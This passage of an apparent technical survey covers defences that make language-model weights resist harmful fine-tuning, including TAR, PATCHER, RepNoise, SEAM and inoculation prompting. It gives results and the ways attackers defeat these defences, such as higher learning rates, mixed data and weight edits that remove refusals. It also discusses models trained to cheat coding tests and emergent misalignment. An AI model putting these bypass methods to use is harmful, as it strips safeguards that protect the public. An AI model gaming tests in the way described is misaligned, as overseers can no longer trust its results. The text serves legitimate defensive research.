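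Henderson and colleagues made the simulated trainer as strong as they could, training its final classifying layer and its learning rate to do well at the harmful task. With only two classes, a model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong answer, but a trainer can undo this by swapping the labels. To prevent this false solution, they refitted the output to the correct labels before measuring the loss, which improved blocking modestly.

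After 50,000 outer steps, they tested the model with 50 fine-tuning trials for each amount of data. The trials varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers were frozen, and they used the best result. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during training was enough to bring performance on the gender task close to that of a random network, even though the real runs took up to 1,000 steps. With no simulated steps, the method had no apparent effect, so removing information from the released weights was not enough, and the training also had to account for later fine-tuning.

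This is encouraging evidence that resistance can last beyond the simulated horizon, but the experiment covers only one two-class task on a very small model. The profession task was also part of the blocked model's training, so good performance on it doesn't show that the model could still learn other harmless tasks.

Deng and colleagues worked with larger image networks. They took a classifier pretrained on ten simple ImageNet classes and used a method called SOPHON to try to prevent fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which stood in for a harmful task. SOPHON alternates between two kinds of update. One simulates 50 fine-tuning steps and makes the resulting network worse at CIFAR-10, and the other trains normally on the original task. The simulated runs vary the learning rate and batch size.

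After 5,000 steps of real fine-tuning, the unprotected classifier reached 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the protected one 15.2%. A network trained from random weights reached 62.7%, so the protected weights were a worse starting point than random ones. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

Deng and colleagues got a similar result with a diffusion model that they wanted to keep from producing faces. After 20 passes through the face data, the model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

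The main classification tests used one optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight updates. With three others, which adapt their step sizes during training, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes. Deng and colleagues continued for another 30. Accuracy reached 78.8% with one of the three and 75.6% with another, while the third averaged 49.8% but varied widely between runs. With the first two, the trainer did 10 to 13 points better than from scratch, although Deng and colleagues estimate that this took about ten times the effort.

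The simulation used only Adam, the same optimiser that reached 75.6%, so an unfamiliar optimiser can't explain that failure. A run of 50 passes takes roughly 12,500 steps, 250 times as many as the simulated run. Under Henderson and colleagues' definition, the protection no longer blocked the task for a trainer with this budget, because the released weights were again a better starting point than random ones. The protection did still increase the training needed for the task.

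### Cross-entropy and entropy

The obvious choice for R is to reverse the trainer's own loss. For classifiers and language models this is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right class or word. Deng and colleagues found that maximising it is unstable. Its slope with respect to the score of class i is

ŷᵢ − yᵢ,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The slope grows as the answers get worse. When a developer makes the answers worse on purpose, the updates therefore get larger, and several runs broke down completely.

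The researchers replaced the cross-entropy with losses whose slopes shrink as the developer nears the goal. One is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right class, so the loss is low when p is low. The other measures how far the predictions are from equal probabilities for all classes. The researchers used these two losses more than 200 times without instability.

Tamirisa and colleagues found a further problem in language models. They capped the cross-entropy to keep it from growing without limit, but the outer loop then found weights that made the simulated trainer's loss rise sharply in the first steps and quickly fall again. Later steps were hardly affected, so the trainer could still reduce its loss.

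They had more success maximising the entropy of the fine-tuned model's predictions,

−Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every word w in the vocabulary.

Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 words and word fragments, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. At that maximum, the cross-entropy is also about 11.76 for any text.

A high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee high entropy. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.001 and one wrong word the remaining 0.999. The cross-entropy is 6.9, but the entropy is only 0.008. Maximizing cross-entropy can produce this confidently wrong model, which a few steps of ordinary training may be enough to correct. An entropy objective would score the model poorly. It favours weights that, after each simulated step of training on hazardous text, still give likely and unlikely words similar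 probabilities.

In the experiments, the simulated trainer's loss eventually stayed high throughout its 64-step run. This result has a plausible explanation, but it doesn't prove that entropy is the best choice.

### TAR on hazardous knowledge

TAR starts with a model that already has some safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that its internal features for hazardous text resembled random vectors. They then trained it for 750 outer steps against simulated fine-tuning. The usefulness term combined the ordinary language-model loss with a penalty for changing the model's internal features on harmless text.

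To save computation, they measured R at regular points along a single 64-step run, for example every fourth step, instead of simulating separate runs of different lengths. The work still took eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 kinds of fine-tuning in biosecurity and 24 in the other two fields, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and whether they used full fine-tuning or LoRA. The default length was 500 steps. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the earlier method that held up best.

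| WMDP accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before fine-tuning | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after fine-tuning | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| LLMU, average after fine-tuning | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

These differences are large, but a trainer who can try 26 methods will keep the best one, so the average understates the risk. Two of the 26 biosecurity runs used only ordinary text, which a determined trainer would be unlikely to choose. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that resistance varied under LoRA and at some learning rates outside the simulated range.

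The training also made the model less useful. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy outside the blocked field fell by an average of 10.6 points. When the blocked field was biosecurity, it fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. A smaller λ reduced the drop, leaving MMLU accuracy at 62.5%, but WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 39.9%.

Both stages of the method were necessary. With only the initial safeguard, the model scored 27.3% on WMDP before fine-tuning and 61.6% after. Without the initial safeguard, the released model scored 47.3% before anyone had fine-tuned it.

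The choice of simulated runs also mattered. Earlier versions of TAR failed when fine-tuning switched between ordinary and hazardous text partway through. When Tamirisa and colleagues added such a run to the simulation, accuracy after real fine-tuning of this kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 kinds of fine-tuning fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can repair a weakness this way only if someone finds it before the release.

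Models trained with TAR resisted fine-tuning for much longer than the simulation lasted. In one run of 1,000 steps, the trainer's loss never fell below 7, whereas with LLMU it fell in under 20 steps to the level at which knowledge returns. The quadratic example has no such plateau. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied K from 8 to 64, longer simulations gave longer plateaus.

They later ran the 1,000-step test with five different orderings of the training data. The plateau held for about 500 steps every time, and after that the loss varied from run to run. The first version of their results missed this because a bug made the tests reuse data orderings from the simulation. They corrected the error after an outside group reported the variation.

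A released model should also remain open to harmless fine-tuning. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when fine-tuning on hazardous text failed to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's general knowledge also ended up low. That damage is acceptable when the trainer has bad intentions, but it could also affect a biologist whose data happen to include related material.

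### TAR on refusals

For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used a different R. The simulated trainer trains the model on harmful answers, and R is low if the model still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer afterward. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. After five kinds of fine-tuning, this rate averaged 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

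That gain is small compared with the drawbacks. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model already complied with 31.4% of the requests, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model, and its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals may be harder to protect because the model keeps its knowledge, so fine-tuning only has to make it comply. But the two experiments also differed in R, in the data and in the number of outer steps (100 for refusals), so we can't determine the reason from these results.

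TAR is much better supported as a defence for knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC and SOPHON to the same language model. With SOPHON, the model scored close to chance on MMLU. With MLAC, it was less useful than with TAR, and its biosecurity accuracy recovered to 50.6%. Both methods were developed on much smaller models, so these results mostly show that they don't transfer without further work.

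### Booster's single step

Booster simulates only one step. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it penalises the drop in harmful loss,

L_h(θ0′) − L_h(θ(1)),

where θ(1) is the result of one step of harmful fine-tuning. The idea is that if one step achieves little, later steps will be slow too.

In the quadratic example, the first step lowers the loss from 50 to 49.0. The drop would be smaller if the released weights were closer to θh, and zero if they were already there. A small drop can therefore mean either that the model resists harmful training or that it is already harmful. Developers need the ordinary safety loss to rule out the second case. The first drop also reflects only the slope at the point of release, so it doesn't show whether resistance will last. Zloczower and colleagues found that longer harmful fine-tuning eroded the resistance of six defences, including Booster.

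### Longer simulations with PATCHER

PATCHER's developers wanted to simulate hundreds of fine-tuning steps, but running a new simulation for each outer update would have taken far too much compute. With 300 steps per simulation and 15,000 outer updates, they would have needed 4.5 million simulated steps. They reused the attack vector from each simulation 1,000 times, which reduced the total to 4,500.

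The method repeats a short cycle 15 times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps, and record the change in its weights as c.
2. For the next 1,000 updates, train the original on safe answers to harmful requests, with the loss ½L_safe(θ0′ + c) + ½L_safe(θ0′).

The first term keeps the model safe after harmful fine-tuning, and the second keeps it safe as released. A run without parallelization took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training on the same safe answers and 2.5 hours for TAR.

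*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* supports this with a bound on the relative error of the outer gradient. If the real trainer takes T steps and the simulation K ≤ T, the error is at most

η [M₋T + M₊G(T − K)] + terms of order η².

M₋ and M₊ are bounds on how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G is a bound on the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation makes the second term smaller, but the first term remains even when K = T because it comes from the first-order approximation. Reusing c for k updates adds only about η²M₋M₊Tk.

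The bound holds for sufficiently small learning rates, and it guarantees progress only while the relative error is below 1. In the quadratic example, the exact error passes 1 after 69 steps. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, so developers can use the bound to understand why longer simulations should help, but not to predict how long a defence will last.

In experiments, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated fine-tuning steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps, with smaller gains after that. Reusing each attack vector for more updates weakened the protection. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 8.8% with 200 updates per vector to 18.2% with 1,000.

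The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The developers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems, and a language model judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Source of the harmful examples | Training on safe answers only | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used in the simulation | 56.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
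| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER did far better than the alternatives when the harmful examples came from the collection used in the simulation. With examples from another collection, Toxic-DPO, it made little difference on AdvBench, though it reduced the rate on a different set of requests from 25.2% to 15.7%. Protection was also weaker on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. With BeaverTails examples, that model's AdvBench rate was 56.4%, compared with 90.7% for training on safe answers only.

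TAR's poor result is weak evidence against the method, because the Qwen model started with no safety training and TAR got only 250 outer steps on it. PATCHER and the ordinary safety training each got 15,000 updates on safe answers, so they had much more opportunity to teach the model to refuse in the first place.

The evidence that PATCHER reduces harmful answers is stronger than the evidence for how much, because the choice of judge affects the main result more than any other detail. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max. For BeaverTails examples, averaged over three sets of requests, it rated 51% of answers harmful after ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. Under four other judges, the first figure was between 13.5% and 21.6% and the second between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER did better under each of them, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points instead of 30. A student's labels agreed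 only moderately with Qwen3-Max's, and the student considered roughly one in five of the answers it had labeled harmful not to be harmful.

The developers also varied the fine-tuning to look for weaknesses. With a learning rate five times the default, PATCHER's attack success rate on AdvBench was 72.0%, compared with 90.0% for ordinary safety training. LoRA at the same higher learning rate gave attack success rates between 67% and 73% on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. At the default learning rate, LoRA appeared almost as harmless against ordinary safety training as against PATCHER, with average attack success rates of 1% to 9%. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the test at the default rate was probably too weak to distinguish between defences.

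One optimiser lowered the average attack success rate to 4.0%, and another raised it to 44.9%. The developers suggest adding higher learning rates and more optimisers to the simulation, the approach Tamirisa and colleagues used to handle the switch between datasets.

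## What other ways are there to build resistance into the weights?

TAR and PATCHER simulate a trainer for dozens or hundreds of steps. Most other defences replace this long simulation with something cheaper. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or 2026, and sorted them by what each one tries to deny the trainer, who needs a model that is both harmful and capable. Twelve are "anchoring" defences, which try to keep the harmful loss L_h high throughout fine-tuning. The other three are "self-destruction" defences, which let L_h fall but try to make the model lose its general abilities along the way. (Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing model counts as anchoring, despite its name.)

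The fifteen defences use four loss templates:

| Template | What the developer adds to ordinary training | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour under any small change | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Meaningless internal activations on harmful text | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A penalty measured after simulated fine-tuning | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
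| Coupling | A link between harmful progress and general damage | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. The survey lists AntiDote, which trains a model against generated LoRA corrections, under robust basins in its table but under look-ahead defences in its text. The table also leaves out some approaches, such as spectral deformation.

All four templates start from an ordinary loss, L_align = L_s + L_c, where L_s is the loss on refusing harmful requests and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. θ stands for the weights during the developer's training, and θ0′ stands for the weights at release.

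### Robust basins

The first template looks for weights whose neighbours are also safe:

minimise max L_align(θ + u) + λL_c(θ) over θ, where the maximum runs over every change u in a bounded set U.

This is adversarial training again, but now the protector uses it, and the same argument applies. If fine-tuning changes the weights by some c in U, then L_align(θ + c) can't exceed its maximum over U, which the developer has already made small. This bound doesn't apply when c is outside U.

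Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, apply the change to activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They had noticed that activations on safety data drift when a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples. If fine-tuning adds W̃ to a layer's table of weights W, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + W̃x, so the trainer's update acts like a perturbation W̃x of the activations. Vaccine estimates the worst perturbation at layer l from a single gradient,

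u_l = ρ · ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖,

where ∇_l L is the slope of the safety loss with respect to that layer's activations, ‖∇L‖ is the size of the slopes at all layers together, and ρ limits the total perturbation. The developer then updates the weights with the perturbation in place. This takes two passes through the model per update and doubles the training time.

The main test used Llama-2-7B and 1,000 fine-tuning examples, mostly film reviews, with a varying share of harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

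| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The Vaccine model was not very safe even before fine-tuning, when it gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of the requests. Vaccine did slow the deterioration, but most of its advantage was gone once 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, unsafe answers fell from 54.4% to 44.2%, but accuracy on the reviews also fell, from 94.4% to 89.0%.

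Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, or VAA, adds the observation that fine-tuning does not erode all refusals equally. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, fine-tuned a safety-trained model once on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples, and recorded which safety examples it got wrong at any point along the way. These form the vulnerable group, which is smaller than the other group, so ordinary training tends to neglect it. For each group i, the loss is

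f_i(θ) = (1 − λ)L_i(θ) + λL_i(θ + u_i), with u_i = α∇L_i / ‖∇L_i‖.

Here, u_i changes the weights themselves. The developer raises λ from 0 to 1 during training and draws more examples from whichever group currently has the higher loss.

Models trained with VAA gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time, averaged over four fine-tuning tasks with 10% harmful data, compared with 34.5% after ordinary safety training and 31.3% with Vaccine. Much of the improvement comes from the grouping. On the film reviews, 20.0% of answers were harmful with the groups and 26.4% without them. Groups computed on a Llama model also worked for a Qwen model, which suggests that some refusals are fragile in many models.

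To get past either defence, the trainer has to move the weights further than the developer allowed for. In tests, VAA weakened gradually. Its harmful rate on the reviews rose from 12.4% when none of the training examples were harmful to 25.3% when 20% were, and from 14.6% after one pass through the data to 20.0% after five. VAA still did better than ordinary safety training in all of these tests.

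### Noise in place of harmful features

The second template tries to destroy the harmful knowledge that refusal training leaves in place:

minimise L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ).

The middle term raises the loss on harmful answers, and R_purge removes structure from the activations on harmful text. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, in which R_purge measures how far those activations are from random draws from a normal distribution. If the activations Z had the same distribution for every harmful text X, the mutual information I(X, Z) would be zero, and Z would carry no information about the text for later layers to use. Zhu and colleagues used the same measure for unlearnable images.

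Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, the dataset they had also used to build the defence. A classifier then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
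| Higher harmful loss, no noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

RepNoise depends on its noise term, which has to change the model's early layers. When Rosati and colleagues left the first ten or so layers unchanged while building the defence, the score after 1,000 examples was 0.73, but leaving the last dozen unchanged hardly affected the result. Without the noise term, the defence changed mainly the last layers, which fine-tuning could easily reverse. RepNoise barely reduced general ability (MMLU accuracy went from 46% to 45%), and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

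However, the harmful text still enters the model at the first layer, and nothing prevents fine-tuning from rebuilding useful features from it. Rosati and colleagues report that higher learning rates and more data can overcome the defence. It held when they fine-tuned on whole categories of harm that they had left out of the defence data, but it failed on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. Harmless training may weaken it too. After one harmless task, the usual 1,000 harmful examples brought the score to 0.27.

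Other groups found RepNoise much less effective. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a protected Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. The model learned more slowly at first, but after about 400 steps its harmful loss was close to that of an undefended model. In the VAA tests, RepNoise's average harmful rate was 32.9%, hardly better than the 34.5% for ordinary safety training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that RepNoise is sensitive to its settings, so another group's version may be weaker than the original. A developer using it would face the same difficulty.

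### Non-transferable learning

Vision researchers had already tried to control which data a model works on, mainly to stop unauthorised use of commercial models. Non-transferable learning, which Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a classifier to do well on a permitted kind of image and badly on another. A second term in the loss pushes apart the model's features for the two kinds, using the same statistical distance that RepNoise uses to compare activations with noise.

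*Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) showed that this barrier was easy to weaken. Slightly altering the permitted images was enough to trigger the errors intended for the blocked kind. Fine-tuning the classifier on altered copies of a tenth of the permitted images, with no blocked images, improved its accuracy on the blocked kind by up to about 72%. The classifier had evidently kept most of what it needed for the blocked images and had learned to fail on anything that looked unfamiliar. To get past the barrier, a trainer therefore only had to make it treat unfamiliar images like familiar ones.

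### SEAM's opposing gradients

Self-destruction defences accept that the trainer will reduce the harmful loss. The fourth template adds a coupling term,

minimise L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ),

meant to ensure that anyone who reduces the harmful loss also damages the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on ordinary data. Their method, SEAM, penalises the cosine of the angle between them,

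L_couple = g_h · g_b / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖),

which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A small step of size η on harmful data changes the ordinary loss by about −η g_h · g_b. When the cosine is negative, the ordinary loss goes up.

Suppose a model has two weights, g_h is (1, 0) and η is 0.1. The trainer's step moves the weights by (−0.1, 0).

| Model | g_b | Cosine | Change in harmful loss | Change in ordinary loss |
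|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SEAM | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| After SEAM | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.10 | +0.08 |

The trainer makes the same progress in both cases, but after SEAM the step also damages the model. The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradients, though. If g_b were (−0.08, 0.06), the cosine would still be −0.8 and the ordinary loss would rise by only 0.008. A well-trained model usually has a small gradient on ordinary data, so one step does little damage, and the gradients have to stay opposed for many steps to do much. Wang and colleagues therefore also raise the harmful loss before release, which forces the trainer into a longer run. A third term trains the model to refuse.

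To minimise the cosine by gradient descent, the developer needs second derivatives, which are too expensive to compute in full for a large model. SEAM needs them only along particular directions d, and it estimates those from two ordinary gradients:

H·d ≈ [g(θ + rd) − g(θ)] / r, with r = 0.001.

The coupling term still roughly triples the training time.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples and repeated each test 20 times. In the table, harm is a classifier's average score out of 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks.

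| Learning rate | No defence: harm | No defence: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

At the two highest rates, the model produced strings of commas and short words, which explains the low harm scores. Before any harmful fine-tuning, its ability score was within a point of the original model's, and it learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original did.

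Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harm score exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30%. No attack in their main comparison on Llama-2 met both conditions, but some attacks in their other tests did. A protected 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a harm score of 17.5 with 40.4% ability at one learning rate. On Llama-2, when the harmful examples came from categories the defence had not covered, the lowest learning rate produced a harm score of 11.7 with 49.7% ability. Both harm scores are still far below those of undefended models.

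A trainer who wants to keep the model useful would also include ordinary data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an ordinary-task loss to the harmful one. As they raised the ordinary-task loss's weight from 0 to 0.2, harm rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. They stopped just short of their own threshold, so the tests don't show what happens at higher weights. Mixing might help because, in two dimensions, some directions lower both losses whenever the cosine between their gradients is above −1.

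The coupling also has no effect on a trainer who does not use gradient descent on harmful data. An existing technique that edits the weights directly to suppress refusals had an attack success rate of 98% on the SEAM model and 99% on the original. A separate defence, extra training on varied refusals, cut the success rate to 36%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a destroyed model with 50 passes through 10,000 examples, but its ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. They conclude that restoring it could take as many resources as training from scratch. But the trainer doesn't need to restore it, because they can start again from the original download with a lower learning rate.

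### Unrelated answers

SDD, short for Self-Degraded Defense, tries to create the same link using only training data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, took 8,000 harmful requests and paired each with a well-written answer to some other question. A request for help with bullying a child might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They filtered out pairs whose texts were too similar, in case an answer accidentally helped, and then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way to

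minimise −log p(unrelated answer | harmful request).

They argue that harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to prefer a harmful answer to the one it would have given before. If the earlier answer was fluent and informative, the model learns to avoid such answers and gets worse at everything. This derivation is loose, so the case for SDD has to come from experiments. The derivation treats the probability of the old answer under the trainer's ideal model as falling during training, although that ideal is a fixed target. And a model could learn to stop answering harmful requests with biographies and still write good biographies when asked.

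After fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, the Llama-2-7b-chat model protected by SDD gave no answers that got the highest harm grade. Without a defence, between 50% and 80% of the model's answers got that grade, as in Qi and colleagues' tests. For the version of Llama-2 without chat training, the rate after 100 examples was 18.1% with SDD and 43.3% without a defence.

The chat model's general ability did fall after harmful fine-tuning, with MMLU accuracy dropping from 47.0% to 29.3%. Harmless fine-tuning instead raised it to 49.1%. But Chen and colleagues give no MMLU score for an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the drop SDD caused. Each test also used only harmful or only harmless data. A trainer who mixed the two would keep giving the model examples of good answers, which might let it learn the harmful task without losing general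 ability.

### CTRAP's collapse after one step

CTRAP has the same aim as SEAM and SDD but belongs to the look-ahead template, with a simulation only one step long. Yi and colleagues thought that removing selected knowledge could not work for long, because a capable model can quickly learn it again. They wanted harmful fine-tuning to destroy that capability too. The developer minimises

L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇L_h(θ)),

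where L_collapse is the average of −log p(e | preceding text) over ordinary conversations, and e is a fixed token such as the word "error". The expression in brackets gives the weights after one step of harmful fine-tuning. The released model should behave normally, but a model that has taken that step should answer everything with "error". Booster also simulates one step, but its penalty is meant to slow the trainer down.

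Yi and colleagues report that their method protected Gemma, Llama and Qwen models better than five alternatives. When they tracked a protected model, L_collapse stayed steady during harmless fine-tuning, rose sharply during harmful fine-tuning and rose more slowly on a mixture of the two. They interpret the rise as the trap activating. But under their formula, a higher L_collapse means the model is less likely to produce the error token. Either the plot uses a different measure from the formula, or the model deteriorated in a way they didn't intend.

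The simulated step also follows the harmful gradient at the released weights, computed on the developer's own harmful data. A trainer who uses different data, or mixes in enough harmless examples, moves the weights in a different direction, and the gradient changes after the first real step anyway. CTRAP therefore works only if the collapse extends well beyond the single step the developer simulated.

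## Can a model be left with nothing to learn from harmful data?

Error-minimising noise protects a photograph by keeping the training loss low. A protector can try for the same effect by adding a component to the model that already produces the answers in the training data, so that the main weights have little to learn during fine-tuning. The protector removes the component afterwards.

In the one-weight model from the quadratic example, for instance, the weight θ starts 10 below θh, the best value for the harmful task. During training, the protector adds a fixed amount s to the weight, so the loss becomes ½(θ + s − θh)². Training moves θ until θ + s equals θh, and then the protector removes s.

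| Amount added (s) | Loss at the start | Distance from θh after training, without s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 25 | 112.5 | 25 |

With s = 10, training never moves the weight. If s is too small, training moves the weight to make up the difference. If s is too large, training moves the weight away from θh to compensate, so the protection can work even when the addition raises the loss.

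### Security vectors

A model that already answers harmful requests has little to learn from harmful examples, but no company would want to deploy it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, get around this by putting the harmful behaviour in a separate set of parameters, which they call security vectors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the main weights θ and train a LoRA correction θs on harmful questions and answers until it reproduces them.
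2. Refine θs so that it keeps working as the main weights change, by solving min E[min L(f(X; θ, θs), Y)], where the inner minimum is over θs and the outer one over θ. For each step of θ, θs takes several.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new data with θs switched on but frozen, so that only θ changes.
4. Switch θs off and use the model with its new main weights.

Step 2 is Huang and colleagues' min-min problem with θs in place of the noise. Zhou and colleagues say they took the problem from that work, and they present their method as a counterpart to unlearnable examples for language models.

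They trained one set of vectors on 100 harmful examples and used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on several other datasets. One of these, AOA, has ten examples that teach the model to be an "absolutely obedient agent" but contain nothing openly harmful. GPT-3.5 graded the model's answers to three sets of harmful requests. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got the worst grade. The last two columns give accuracy on school mathematics problems, which was 22.2% before fine-tuning.

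| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate, ordinary | Harmfulness rate, with vectors | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOA | 60% | 0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% | 19.6% | 20.5% |

The model could still learn other things. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the 1,000 harmful examples with questions about invented people, the model learned every answer about those people and its harmfulness rate stayed at 0%. After training on AOA with the vectors, it called itself an obedient agent but refused to explain shoplifting.

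The harmful data still seems to have had some effect. With 1,000 examples, the model's mathematics score fell by almost two points even with the vectors on. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have picked up some unforeseen behaviour from the data, or that the long training itself lowered the score, but they did not test which explanation is right.

The vectors' effectiveness also depends on the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors worked less well when fine-tuning used five times the rate they had been trained at, but new vectors trained at the higher rate were effective. Rosati and colleagues found a similar weakness when they compared security vectors with RepNoise. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, a model with security vectors had a harm score of 0.08 at the lowest learning rate but 0.66 at the highest, close to the score of an undefended model.

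### Inoculation prompting

A protector can use an instruction instead of extra parameters. Two groups proposed this in October 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting. The protector adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request when the model is deployed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming solutions that cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model learned to cheat less and wrote more correct programs than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, even though every training solution cheated. They suggest it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

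They also sketch a theory that closely matches the one-weight example. Let T_data be the level of a trait in the training answers, and T_prompt the level that the model shows before training when it gets the instruction. The trait then changes by

k (T_data − T_prompt),

where k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to use without it. If the instruction already brings out as much of the trait as the data contain, the change is zero. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. The theory also predicts that instructions that bring out more of the behaviour beforehand should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth they could not apply the test, because the model had no instruction training and none of the prompts made it cheat.

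The other paper, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, shows how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three datasets, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

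Their explanation is that the instruction makes the data less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model as a whole. In one test, they first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then protected against learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. A similar prompt naming Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, gave much weaker protection against learning to write in capitals.

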